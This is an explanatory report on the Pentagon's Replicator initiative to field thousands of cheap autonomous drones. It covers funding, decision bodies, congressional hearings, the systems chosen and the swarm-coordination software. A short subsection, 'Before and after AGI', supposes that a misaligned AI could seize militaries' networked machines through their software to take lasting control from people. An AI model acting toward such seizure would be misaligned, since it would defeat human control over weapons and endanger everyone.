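# The Pentagon's Replicator initiative and how fast militaries field autonomous weapons before AGI

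## What Replicator promised in August 2023

Replicator was a plan by the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems, from small drones to boats, by August 2025. By then, the armed forces had received hundreds.

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 at an industry conference in Washington. Breaking Defense's *‘Replicator’ revealed* (2023) reports that she said American forces still benefited from weapons that were "large, exquisite, expensive, and few", but that the shift towards ones that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" had been too slow. She gave the Pentagon 18 to 24 months to field systems that were "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them, and autonomous, meaning able to carry out some part of a mission without a person controlling that part.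 Hicks wanted them to keep working together when radio links were weak or jammed, according to The War Zone's *Replicator Is DOD’s Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), and a remotely piloted drone cannot do that.

Hicks named no models because nobody had chosen any yet. *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (Department of Defense, 2023) records a second speech, on 6 September, in which she described what the systems might include: solar-powered pods of sensors floating at sea, ground vehicles that carry supplies or scout ahead of troops, satellites launched scores at a time, and flocks of aircraft. This range makes the promised "multiple thousands" hard to interpret, because a thousand hand-launched drones would count the same as a thousand boats despite being a very different force.

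Hicks also wanted a way of buying that the Pentagon could use "again and again" on other problems, and the name Replicator refers to this aim as much as to the drones. She said earlier reforms had helped new technology at several points, but scaling it up "still feels quite elusive". *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), an insider history that Hicks wrote with her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman, describes the drones as the test case, because a hard deadline watched by the most senior officials would expose whatever was slowing purchases down. Replicator could therefore speed up later programmes even if it missed its target for drones, and meeting the target would not guarantee any wider change.

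### The case for large numbers

Hicks began with what she saw as China's biggest military advantage, mass, meaning more ships, more missiles and more people. General David Berger, who commanded the US Marine Corps until 2023, had reached a similar view several years earlier. In *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), a panel transcript from Brookings, he recalled concluding that China could out-produce the United States and that better technology would no longer make up the difference. He described autonomous systems as a way to "make yourself bigger than you are".

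The United States could not match Soviet production of conventional weapons either, as War on the Rocks recounts, so it invested in more capable ones. Those weapons then became steadily more expensive. Paul Scharre, in *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023), told a House subcommittee that rising unit costs had forced the military to buy fewer and fewer ships and aircraft, until it had too few for a war on the scale of one with China. Scharre, an analyst who had earlier led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, wanted to add cheap uncrewed systems while keeping carriers and stealth bombers, as did Hicks.

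Ukraine was already using drones on a large scale. Scharre cited an estimate by two British researchers that the country was losing 10,000 drones a month in 2023 and replacing them with cheap commercial models. If the American target of "multiple thousands" meant 3,000, Ukraine would have lost that many in nine days. The comparison is rough, since most of the Ukrainian losses were small machines and Hicks also had self-piloting ships in mind, but it suggests that Replicator was only a first step toward fielding autonomous systems in large numbers.

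According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon sees two advantages in using large numbers of drones. The first is dispersal. An enemy who sinks a large warship removes all of its weapons and sensors at once, while an enemy who shoots down 100 of 1,000 drones still faces 900 and has to find each one before attacking it. The second is cost, because the defender must use something much more expensive than the drone to stop it.

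The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one drone divided by what that drone cost the attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker sends 100 drones at $50,000 each, or $5 million in all. If the defender stops each drone with one $1 million missile, it spends $100 million, and the ratio is 20 to 1 in the attacker's favour. If the defender fires two missiles per drone to be safe, the ratio is 40 to 1.

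The size of a defender's missile stock matters at least as much as money. A defender with 400 missiles who fires them in pairs has none left after 200 drones, which cost the attacker $10 million, and whatever comes next gets through. Ukraine faced a similar problem with the Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone that cost around $100,000. Scharre reported that Ukrainian troops let it fly, even though drones of this sort find targets for artillery, because shooting it down would have used up scarce medium-range missiles and Russia had plenty more drones.

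The argument has limits, because a $1 million missile that saves a $2 billion ship is worth its price whatever the drone cost. The ratio also reverses if the defender finds a cheap enough answer. With a gun or small interceptor at $5,000 a shot, the attacker in the example pays ten times what the defender does. The argument also depends on drones staying cheap. Aditi Kumar, formerly the second-ranking official at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that ran Replicator, told the Brookings panel that American prices were closer to $150,000 to $200,000 for a type of drone that ought to cost $10,000 to $50,000. At $200,000, the ratio in the example drops from 20 to 1 to 5 to 1. Keeping drones cheap is harder in the Pacific, where they must fly much further and so need bigger airframes and more fuel. Scharre also expected the Pentagon's habit of adding requirements and protection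 to make cheap weapons expensive.

### How the Pentagon normally buys a weapon

Hicks admitted that her goal was "easier said than done". The ordinary route from an idea to a usable weapon has six steps.

1. Requirement. A military service, or one of the commands that run US forces in each region, sets out what it lacks. Other offices confirm the need one after another, and officials then pick a system to meet it. Hicks and Sherman put this at one to two years.
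2. Budget request. The service works the purchase into the Pentagon's next budget. According to Federal News Network, that process starts more than two years before anyone spends the money.
3. Appropriation. Congress votes the money for a fiscal year that begins on 1 October. When it is late, a stopgap law called a continuing resolution holds spending at the previous year's level, and new programmes cannot start, as Breaking Defense explains. The delay can last four to six months. Hicks and Sherman count nearly five years in total under such laws between 2011 and Replicator's launch.
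4. Contract. Officials invite bids and sign with a supplier. There is no set length for this, and a dispute can stretch it badly: Scharre cites a $10 billion cloud-computing contract that lost three and a half years to protests and lawsuits before the Pentagon gave up on it.
5. Testing. Engineers try the weapon out, fix what fails and try again. A newly designed aircraft can need years of this, and a drone already on sale far less.
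6. Training. Units learn to use the weapon, while the service works out tactics, assigns people and finds somewhere to keep it. The Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?* (2025) treats these changes as one of the two main internal obstacles to using uncrewed systems, next to the slow buying process. For small systems the first round can be quick. Some units finished training within about three months of Replicator's first deliveries.

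The steps overlap, so the figures do not simply add up. The largest programmes now take an average of more than 12 years in total to deliver a first usable capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. In 2023 Scharre gave the figure as 11. But these programmes are mostly for things like submarines, bombers and missiles, so they are a poor comparison for a drone that one soldier can carry. The Pentagon's faster track for prototypes and quick purchases, which allows five years, is a fairer comparison. Even there, GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered between 2018 and 2025 did so with technology that was not ready.

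Replicator's two-year deadline ruled out the normal purchasing process. In August 2023 the budget for fiscal year 2024 was already before Congress, so a new purchase would have had to go into the next one. The money would then have arrived in October 2024 at the earliest, leaving less than eleven months. Hicks therefore asked for no new money in the first year, looked mostly for systems that already existed, and had officials run their usual checks in parallel instead of in sequence. Rather than pass a memo from office to office for weeks, they settled the matter on one secure call.

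The Pentagon had moved this fast before, but in wartime. Robert Gates, defense secretary during the Iraq war, pushed through a crash purchase of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles against the advice of his senior officials. One of the programme's managers later credited its success to constant support from the top and an "almost unlimited budget", which he thought most programmes could never have. Hicks had the support but not an almost unlimited budget. William Greenwalt, an analyst who testified at the same hearing as Scharre, thought the plan would fail under normal rules. He said the buying system was "simply not capable" of working to such a timetable except in very limited circumstances.

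### The valley of death

Many promising weapons never get past a working prototype. People in the defence business call the gap between prototype and purchase the valley of death, and the budget cycle explains much of it. Congress generally funds research and purchases separately. A company can build a prototype with research money, do well in trials, and then find that no service has a formal requirement for the weapon or has budgeted for it.

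If the trial succeeds in January 2024, the request for fiscal year 2025 is already almost finished, so the first purchase money can come only with the 2026 budget, in October 2025. The company has to pay its engineers and keep a factory ready for 21 months without an order. A large contractor can live on its other business, but a start-up may well not survive.

Hicks and Sherman describe several such valleys: between basic research and development, between a prototype and a programme with its own budget line, and between that programme and production in useful numbers. They think some filtering is healthy, since most ideas should not reach the troops, but they also think the existing filter stops good designs and favours established firms. Immature technology causes delays as well as slow paperwork. In an earlier Pentagon scheme for testing new equipment in the field, only nine of the first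 23 projects proved mature enough to hand over to the services. Hicks intended Replicator to cross the valley between prototype and mass production, which she considered the hardest.

### From "selected" to "fielded"

Officials, companies and reporters have used a handful of words for Replicator's progress as if they meant the same thing. They describe five stages of a purchase:

- Selected: senior officials have approved a model.
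- Ordered: the government has signed a contract for a certain number.
- Delivered: the manufacturer has handed the systems over.
- Accepted: the government has checked them against the contract and taken ownership.
- Fielded: a unit holds them, and has the training and equipment to use them.

A single batch can go through all five quite fast. Hicks approved the first Replicator systems in December 2023, and the first deliveries came in May 2024. Defense Daily's *First Units Using Initial Replicator Systems Now* (2024) reported that by 7 August the first units had completed their training and were operating the equipment. The first batch, whose size the Pentagon did not disclose, therefore went from selection to fielding in under eight months.

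Hicks's stated goal was "to field" multiple thousands of systems. T.S. Allen, an army officer who directed the drone effort at DIU until about two months before the deadline, told the Brookings panel that his team had delivered hundreds by the time he left and had put thousands more on contract. He considered that a success. The Congressional Research Service, relying on a former official, wrote that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds. The promise was kept only if systems on order count as fielded, and even the hundreds Allen's team delivered may not all have been with trained units.

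### Before and after AGI

This pace also matters to people who study risks from AI. Some of them fear that a future AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and that it will try to take lasting control from people. The force it could use depends partly on what armies have already built. Until there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, armies automate at the speed of the process above, with its requirements, budget votes, contracts and training. If they have handed much of their fighting power to networked machines by the time a misaligned AI appears, it might seize those machines through their software. Otherwise it would have to work through people, or wait for robots and weapons built after AGI. By then AI could design the machines and run most of the factories, and a two-year budget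 cycle might no longer set the speed. Replicator is therefore much stronger evidence about the pace before AGI than about the pace afterwards.

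## How Replicator was funded and run, August 2023 to mid-2024

Replicator had no budget of its own. In September 2023, DefenseScoop reported, Hicks confirmed that it was not a new "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a purchase with its own place in the budget. The military services would buy the drones with funds they already had or were about to get. Hicks would steer those funds, and DIU would run the effort day to day.

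The timing of the budget cycle explains part of this, and politics explains the rest. In July 2023, a month before the launch, a Senate Appropriations Committee report objected to Pentagon requests for broad authority to start programmes between budgets. The committee thought this would undermine Congress's constitutional control of spending. It added that the Pentagon had not fully used its existing powers to move money, and that buying went faster when the services ran their own purchases. Hicks and Sherman read this as an offer from the Senate to cooperate if Replicator kept to existing rules and left the services in charge of contracts. Hicks's team put the cost at about $500 million in each of the first two years.

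Hicks had her own reason to want the services involved. As defense secretary, Robert Gates had set up a central task force to get surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan quickly. It succeeded, but in Hicks and Sherman's view it did little to change how the services bought things afterwards.

### Who could decide what

| Body | Led by | Role in Replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy's Innovation Steering Group (DISG) | Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Met every quarter, chose which military problem to tackle and reviewed the proposed systems. Hicks gave the final approval. |
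| Defense Innovation Working Group (DIWG) | Doug Beck, director of DIU | Met about once a month, settled disputes between offices and sent proposals up to the steering group. |
| DIU | Beck, with Aditi Kumar as his deputy | Coordinated everyone else, ran competitions for new designs and sent Hicks weekly progress reports. |
| Military services | Their civilian secretaries | Nominated systems, paid for much of the programme and managed their own contracts. |
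| Regional commands, above all Indo-Pacific Command | Their commanders | Stated what they needed and offered systems they had already tried. |
| Four committees of Congress | Their chairs and senior minority members | Could refuse large transfers of money. |

Only the defense secretary outranks the deputy, so Hicks could overrule any Pentagon office that held up a purchase. Officials below that level ordinarily can't push a weapon through alone, because many others can block it. The steering group had nearly the same members as the council that approves military requirements, and this overlap helped win over the services, according to the Belfer Center study. Hicks had announced Replicator without a formal requirement, which is usually the first step. DIU later asked the Joint Staff, which works for the country's top officers, to find requirements it had already approved that fit the chosen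 drones.

Her authority stopped at the Pentagon's door, however. Congress controlled the money, and she had deliberately left most of the contracts with the services.

### Where the $1 billion came from

Fiscal year 2024 began on 1 October 2023, but Congress did not pass a defence budget for it until the following March. Hicks approved the first drones in December, about three months before there was a 2024 budget to buy them.

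In February 2024 the Pentagon sent Congress a classified spending plan and asked to reprogram $300 million, which means moving money that Congress approved for one purpose to another. For weapons purchases that year, any move above $15 million or 20 percent of a budget line, whichever was lower, needed approval from the armed services and appropriations committees in both houses. The Pentagon proposed taking the money from accounts where spending was too slow to use it all.

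Senate appropriators then cancelled the money in the accounts the Pentagon had offered and approved it again for Replicator in the 2024 budget, rather than wait for all four committees to work through the request. The published explanation of that budget lists "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, spread over several unidentified lines. Hicks and Sherman write that the total was higher. The Pentagon and Congress had agreed to publish only a rough figure, because naming the budget lines would have shown which kinds of drone the Pentagon was buying.

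On 11 March 2024, as the Pentagon released its request for fiscal 2025, Hicks gave the figure that people usually quote: about $1 billion over two years, in roughly equal halves. The Congressional Research Service lists three amounts that add up to it:

- $300 million from the reprogramming request, which it labels fiscal 2023
- $200 million in fiscal 2024 appropriations
- $500 million requested for fiscal 2025

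The Pentagon labelled the years differently. The Washington Times (2024) reported in May that the Pentagon said it had allocated about $500 million to Replicator in fiscal 2024, which matches the first two amounts combined. Both labels make sense, because Congress had originally voted the $300 million for 2023 but the Pentagon was moving it during 2024.

The $500 million total for the first year is more certain than its split into $300 million and $200 million. Senator Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, also wrote in April 2025 that Replicator had spent $500 million so far. If the appropriators voted some of the $300 million again in the 2024 budget, as Hicks and Sherman describe, the published $200 million may include part of it, and adding the two figures would count that part twice.

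In November 2023 Hicks had publicly estimated the cost at about 0.5 percent of the defence budget, then more than $800 billion. That would be over $4 billion, four times what she announced in March 2024. DIU's 2024 budget of $983 million, which is easy to mistake for Replicator's $1 billion, paid for all of DIU's work, of which Replicator was only a part.

The second half of the money did not arrive as planned. Congress passed no regular defence budget for fiscal 2025 and kept the Pentagon on stopgap funding all year. In July 2025, eight weeks before the deadline for fielding the drones, Congress passed a reconciliation law (a special budget law outside the yearly appropriations) with a $500 million line that appeared to match Replicator's request.

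### The October 2023 hearing

The House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024) is the transcript of a hearing that its technology subcommittee held on 19 October 2023, seven weeks after Replicator's launch. The witnesses were Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and two other outside analysts, William Greenwalt and Paul Scharre, and no Pentagon official testified.

Greenwalt liked the idea of thousands of cheap autonomous sensors and weapons, but he said the odds were "pretty much stacked against success". He expected Replicator to fail unless the Pentagon took it outside the normal rules for buying and budgeting, and he pointed to three legal ways around them:

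- Rapid acquisition authority lets the Pentagon move money first and notify Congress afterwards.
- "Other transactions" are contracts free of most purchasing regulations. Officials can sign one in as little as 30 days, without the usual protests from losing bidders.
- The middle tier of acquisition, the faster track for prototypes and quick purchases, avoids much of the ordinary process for requirements and approvals.

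Congress had created or widened these routes about eight years earlier, and Greenwalt thought the Pentagon had since weakened the last two by restoring old rules. In a statement from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), Hicks agreed that the necessary powers existed, describing Replicator as a way to use authorities that Congress had "already granted". Replicator used them only in part, because DIU signed "other transactions" for the competitions it ran, but the Pentagon used the slower method of asking Congress first for the $300 million.

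Clark thought Replicator was aimed at the wrong problem. In a war over Taiwan, China would be fighting close to home and could build targets for less than it would cost the United States to hit them, so he thought the United States could not win by trying to match China's numbers. He wanted drones that commanders could combine in new ways to upset Chinese planning. That requires shared software and networks, and he doubted that the services would manage it if DIU just handed them vehicles and left them to make the connections. He also said American industry was not ready to produce on the scale Hicks wanted after years of weak demand from the Pentagon.

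Scharre was the most supportive, calling the effort "necessary" and a decade late. He recalled that the Pentagon had bought surveillance aircraft, bomb-detection equipment and armoured vehicles quickly for Iraq and Afghanistan, but only because the defense secretary personally stepped in each time. When a congressman asked when Replicator would match Ukraine's drone capabilities, Scharre replied that it would not on any current timeline, because it did not aim for Ukraine's numbers.

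The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, worried most that Replicator would take money from missiles. Without new money, the Pentagon would have to fund it by cutting something else, and munitions budgets are among the easiest to cut. The witnesses disagreed on how much this mattered. Clark would have accepted slightly fewer missiles in return for a working drone force. Greenwalt said one of his biggest concerns was that other urgent needs would lose money, and Scharre preferred to cut ground forces and older short-range aircraft. Hicks said publicly in November that she would not take money from munitions critical to a war in the Pacific.

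Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked what the witnesses wanted to see within a year. Greenwalt wanted troops to have equipment and already be suggesting improvements. Clark wanted frequent rounds of prototypes instead of one or two exercises a year, and Scharre wanted users and developers to work closely together. The first units were using their drones by the following August, which met at least the first part of what Greenwalt wanted.

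### The dispute over secrecy

Gallagher complained that two months into an 18-month schedule, Congress, companies and the public were "still left without any details". He supported the goal but did not know what the Pentagon planned to buy, whether it was feasible or which Chinese capabilities it was meant to counter. Khanna added that briefing Congress was like briefing the American public. Clark credited the hearing with getting the Pentagon to start talking. Gallagher and Khanna both asked for Hicks to testify.

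The Pentagon said it withheld details for operational security. Hicks and her advisers wanted China to know that large numbers of drones were coming and roughly when, but not which ones or how American forces would use them. They feared that Chinese and Russian spies would steal designs from the manufacturers, many of them small firms new to defence work, so they checked each company's computer security before naming it. Chinese state television broadcast a programme about Replicator three days after the launch.

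Some of the delay arose because DIU, which had always worked with unclassified commercial technology, had never received the power to classify information. Another Pentagon office had to write the rules on what to keep secret, and it finished them in the spring of 2024. DIU wanted to name more of the systems because start-ups needed to show investors that the Pentagon was buying from them.

Security is a good reason to hide how drones will be used but a weaker one to hide the program's total cost. Hicks and Sherman concede that giving an overall figure and explaining the funding earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. Closed briefings won over some lawmakers. After one, Gallagher told a reporter in December 2023 that Replicator was "moving in the right direction". But the briefings also took time. DIU gave several dozen to members of Congress and their staff, and the Belfer Center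 study found that dealing with appropriators took far more of DIU's attention than it had expected. The public still cannot calculate what Replicator paid per drone, because the Pentagon has not published the quantities or contract values.

### Faster money, slower contracts

| Date | Event | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2023 | Hicks announces Replicator | |
| 28 September 2023 | The steering group meets for the first time | 1 month |
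| Shortly before Christmas 2023 | Hicks approves the first systems | Almost 4 months |
| February 2024 | The Pentagon asks Congress to move $300 million | About 6 months |
| March 2024 | Congress passes the 2024 defence budget | About 7 months |
| 6 May 2024 | The Pentagon names the first system | Just over 8 months |
| By 23 May 2024 | Troops receive the first deliveries | Almost 9 months |

The first Replicator drones reached troops more than four months before October 2024, the earliest the ordinary budget could have funded them. They also arrived well before February to August 2025, the period Kumar had given for fielding the first batch, according to the Department of Defense. Greenwalt told the hearing that major weapons take almost eight years before a programme starts and another 11 after that.

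Replicator could move faster partly because its first systems were existing products or close to it. Deliveries began only about two months after Congress passed the budget, which suggests that the manufacturers already had production lines running and the services already had contracts they could use. Replicator shortened the time it took to choose a system and find the money, but this does not show how fast the Pentagon could develop a new weapon or how fast factories could build thousands.

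Relying on the services also caused delays. Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, who interviewed 29 people for the Belfer Center study, found that the services resisted most once they learned they would have to pay for much of Replicator at the expense of other programmes. This resistance was the biggest obstacle DIU faced. Hicks had told only a few people about the plan before the launch so that nobody could weaken it. The secrecy worked, but it left the services less time to arrange training, staff and maintenance for the new drones.

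Two officials who had worked on Replicator said in interviews for Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that because the funding flowed through the services, the services insisted on using their existing contracts instead of faster methods. A committee of the services also managed the selection, which left decisions to officers who may have lacked the technical expertise to make them. After the Pentagon chose the Switchblade, a small drone that explodes on its target, one office managed it as an aircraft and another as a munition.

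Two unnamed officials are weak evidence for how the whole programme worked. An existing contract can also be the quickest way to buy more of a product already in use, though it is a poor way to bring in a new supplier or a cheaper design. DIU instead publishes a problem, takes short proposals for about ten days and then negotiates a contract over two to three months, although its average rose to more than six months in fiscal 2023. In May 2024 Beck told a conference of AI companies that the obstacle to speed was the government's culture, not technology or money. If the officials are right, money mattered more than Beck suggested, because paying for the drones gave the services a say in how to buy them.

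DIU could have avoided this by buying everything itself, but Senate appropriators tended to resist funds managed by the defense secretary's staff, and Hicks could not count on getting one. Realistically, she could either work through the services or wait for a later budget. She relied on the services even more for the second batch of systems, which she approved in the summer of 2024, because whoever nominated a system had to find the money for everything except shared software.

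The Pentagon changed the schedule for Replicator 2, the follow-on effort to defend bases against small drones. Its 24-month period would begin only after Congress approved the funding. Under that rule, the first Replicator's deadline would have been March 2026 instead of August 2025.

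## Which systems were chosen in 2024, and why those

The Pentagon publicly named four of the drones it chose for Replicator, along with an Air Force project that was still testing prototypes. Anonymous sources also identified an underwater vehicle. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the total was about a dozen systems, so roughly half the list is still secret.

| System | Maker | Task | Reach | Price | State in 2024 |
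|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | Dives into a target and explodes | About 25 miles from its operator, 40 minutes in the air | $100,000 or more | In production and in use in Ukraine |
| Altius-600 | Anduril | Dives into a target and explodes | Beyond the operator's line of sight | Not announced | In trials with the Marine Corps |
| Ghost-X | Anduril | Scouts for small Army units | About 6 miles | Not announced | On commercial sale |
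| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | Scouts for small Army units | About 6 miles | Not announced | On commercial sale |
| Dive-LD | Anduril | Surveillance and mine-hunting under water | 10 days, down to 6,000 metres | About $2.5 million | Under a Navy prototype contract, with a larger factory planned |

Hicks named the Switchblade 600 on 6 May 2024 but gave only general categories for the rest of the first batch, according to Seapower's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024). The Switchblade is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle while its operator looks for a target. One soldier can launch the 33-pound aircraft from a tube, and it carries the same warhead as the Javelin anti-tank missile, according to The War Zone (TWZ).

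The Switchblade 600 was an easy choice for a programme that had to move quickly, because American forces had used smaller Switchblades for more than a decade and AeroVironment was already making the 600. In March 2024 the Army picked it for LASSO, its own programme for loitering munitions, and asked Congress for $120.6 million, according to Army Recognition's *US Army chooses AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 loitering munition for LASSO Program* (2024).

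The Switchblade's performance in Ukraine is disputed. The Pentagon said in its announcement that the drone had shown its usefulness there. Steckler writes that it struggled because limited early testing had left it unprepared for Russian jamming. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that the Army had since chosen a lighter model for LASSO, the Switchblade 400, with a ready-to-fire round of 39 pounds. A complete Switchblade 600 system weighs 120 pounds.

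The Pentagon named the other three drones, the Ghost-X, C-100 and Altius-600, in a November 2024 statement reproduced in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024). The Ghost-X and C-100 are scouts, so some of the promised "multiple thousands" would not have been weapons. According to Janes, the Army had selected both that September to replace an older drone, the Raven. The Altius-600 went to the Marine Corps, whose commandant said Replicator was helping Marines experiment with such weapons before deciding what to buy.

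The Pentagon has never confirmed that it chose the Dive-LD for Replicator. DefenseScoop's *Second Replicator tranche to include Anduril’s autonomous underwater drones* (2024) cites unnamed sources who said the Navy's office for advanced undersea systems had put it forward. The Dive-LD weighs three tons and is cheap only compared with a crewed submarine. Cushman reported in *Anduril builds new factory in Rhode Island to meet growing AUV demand* that Anduril planned to make more than 200 a year. At $2.5 million each, 200 would cost $500 million, equal to Replicator's entire planned spending for a year.

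### Boats and prototypes

The first batch also included uncrewed boats and defences against drones. On 30 January 2024, about a month after Hicks approved the batch, DIU opened a boat competition called Production-Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary (PRIME). TWZ reported that DIU wanted small interceptors that could work in swarms and at least find and shadow other vessels. More than 100 companies applied, and the Pentagon expected to sign several contracts that summer.

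The Pentagon said PRIME would "diversify" its suppliers of uncrewed boats, which suggests it already had at least one. Hicks selected the PRIME boats only as a type, before anyone had picked a design. Other maritime systems in the batch were classified.

The Congressional Research Service also lists the DroneHunter F700, made by Fortem Technologies, among the reported choices. Its source is the announcement of a purchase in January 2026 for Replicator 2, so the DroneHunter was probably not chosen in 2024.

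In its November announcement, the Pentagon added the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, a modular uncrewed aircraft on which engineers can test new parts and ways of using weapons. Anduril, Integrated Solutions for Systems, Leidos Dynetics and Zone 5 Technologies were supplying prototypes. The Air Force and DIU planned to spend the next year developing and demonstrating them before putting some into mass production. But in the same announcement, the Pentagon promised to field the chosen systems by Replicator's deadline of August 2025, three months before that year would end.

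The second batch also includes cheap long-range strike weapons and more uncrewed maritime systems, but their details are still secret. The Pentagon said it had considered more than 500 companies across both batches and given contracts to more than 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. These figures don't show how the money was divided.

### Software for drones that work together

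On 20 November 2024 DIU announced contracts with seven software companies. One group's software had to keep drones in contact under jamming, and the other's had to coordinate large numbers of different machines.

| Project | Job | Proposals | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORIENT (Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology) | Keep a network working under jamming | 130 from 119 companies | Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI, Viasat |
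| ACT (Autonomous Collaborative Teaming) | Coordinate mixed groups of machines | 165 from 132 companies | Anduril, L3Harris, Swarm Aero |

A jammer drowns out the radio signal between a drone and its operator. DIU's answer, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts*, was to connect long-distance links to local mesh networks, in which each machine passes on messages for its neighbours. If a drone loses its direct link to its operator, messages can travel through a second drone and then a boat with a working long-distance link. Viasat was to supply software that manages these connections across different types of vehicle.

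ACT was meant to let software divide a task among networked machines, an ability the Pentagon calls collaborative autonomy. Suppose a boat detects a ship, a scout drone has to identify it and a loitering munition has to attack it. Without such software, three operators with three control systems must agree on which machine goes where, and with hundreds of machines that becomes impossible. According to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024), Anduril's product, Lattice, was to coordinate thousands of machines even without satellite navigation or reliable communications. Army Technology reported that L3Harris had to build the operators' screens, act as systems integrator and supply coordination software of its own.

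Some evidence suggested that this could work on a small scale. Anduril said that in an Army test Lattice had let one soldier manage a team of uncrewed aircraft that found, identified and destroyed an anti-aircraft missile site, according to Washington Technology's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024). But that is the maker's own account, and coordinating a team of aircraft is far simpler than coordinating thousands of machines from rival companies.

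All seven contracts were for prototypes, and DIU signed them only about nine months before the deadline. DIU did not disclose their value or schedule, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU picks 7 companies to support Replicator autonomy, C2 efforts*. The Pentagon was therefore buying drones before it had the software to make them work as a group.

DIU chose to buy software separately from hardware. According to the Belfer Center study, this lets more developers compete and lets drones gain new abilities without being replaced. But when one company's drone crashes while running another's software, each company has a reason to blame the other. Companies that build complete systems told the researchers that the technical case for separation was strongest when one firm still controlled both parts. Updates were also slower than on a phone because security rules and limited bandwidth forced the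 companies' technicians to visit the drones in person.

### How officials chose

Hicks and Sherman describe a search that began with what the services and regional commands already had. DIU and other offices matched their nominations to military needs and asked practical questions:

- How many can the existing production line make, and how many could it make later?
- What would each one probably cost in large numbers?
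- Is there already a contract that the Pentagon can use to buy it?
- How much money is missing, and where could it come from?

Hicks approved some nominations and sent others back for more development or analysis. Some of the nominations she sent back returned in the second batch, but most of that batch was new.

These questions favoured designs that the Pentagon could buy at once and that a service already wanted. Every publicly known aircraft or underwater vehicle had a service programme or contract behind it. In February 2024, for example, the Navy hired Anduril to build prototypes from the Dive family, according to ASDNews' *DIU Awards Anduril Contract to Innovate New Capabilities for Undersea Warfare* (2024). A former official told the Belfer Center researchers that such programmes had been "autonomy orphans", which the services funded but ranked below ships, fighter jets and long-range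 artillery, and that Replicator turned them into "winners".

This makes Replicator's effect hard to measure. The Army's $120.6 million request for LASSO could have bought about 1,200 Switchblades at $100,000 each, or fewer after other costs. Some of the Switchblades Replicator delivered might therefore have reached the Army anyway, but later.

A committee of the military services managed the selection. The services had to provide much of the money, so they had good reason to nominate systems they were already buying. Such a committee is less likely to pick a cheap design from an unfamiliar company, even if that design would be better value.

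Two Pentagon programme offices shared the Switchblade purchase. The Pentagon has since replaced its programme offices with executives who each control a whole family of related weapons. That should prevent a similar split, but Steckler warns that it burdens one office with specialist work, such as checking airworthiness and cybersecurity, that several teams used to share.

### Were some of them only concepts?

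In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator was behind schedule (summarised in Taipei Times, 2025) and that some systems were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials chose them (quoted in Responsible Statecraft, *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*). The Journal's sources said this was true of three of the dozen or so systems.

The public record supports at least part of this. The Enterprise Test Vehicle was openly a prototype, and DIU had not yet picked its PRIME boats when Hicks approved the first batch. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge in a footnote that some nominated systems needed more hardware or software development. Outsiders cannot check the more serious claim, that a system existed only as a concept, without the names.

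Kumar, who had left DIU by then, defended the mixture. WJBC quotes her as telling the Journal that DIU wanted to fill gaps and create more competition: "Let's scale what's scalable, and then let's find other technology that might be promising." This is a reasonable way to build an industry over several years, but it is harder to reconcile with a promise to field everything within two, because a prototype that needs another year of work can use up most of the time available to mass-produce it.

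### What $1 billion could buy

Critics often compare the Switchblade with the FPV drones used in Ukraine, which are small and steered by a pilot who sees through the drone's camera. The cheapest cost about $300 in Ukraine, according to Responsible Statecraft. American versions cost far more, partly because of limits on Chinese parts in US weapons. The table uses an assumed price of $5,000 for an American FPV drone and shows how many of each system Replicator's whole planned budget could have bought.

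| System | Price each | Number for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Dive-LD | $2.5 million | 400 |
| Switchblade 600 | $100,000 | 10,000 |
| American FPV drone | $5,000 | 200,000 |

These are upper limits because they assume no spending on software, training or spare parts. The weapons also aren't equivalent. One Switchblade costs as much as 20 FPV drones at $5,000 each. Steckler cites an estimate that only 10 to 20 percent of drones in Ukraine reach their targets without AI-assisted navigation, so 20 FPV drones might produce two to four hits, while a Switchblade can produce at most one. FPV drones look like better value at short range, even though each flight needs a pilot. But most cannot reach a tank 25 miles away or carry a warhead as powerful as a Javelin's.

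Price therefore limited how large Replicator could become, but it does not explain why deliveries were only in the hundreds by August 2025. At about $100,000 each, 3,000 Switchblades would have cost about $300 million, less than a third of the budget, and the first year's $500 million could have bought 5,000. Five hundred drones at that price would have cost $50 million.

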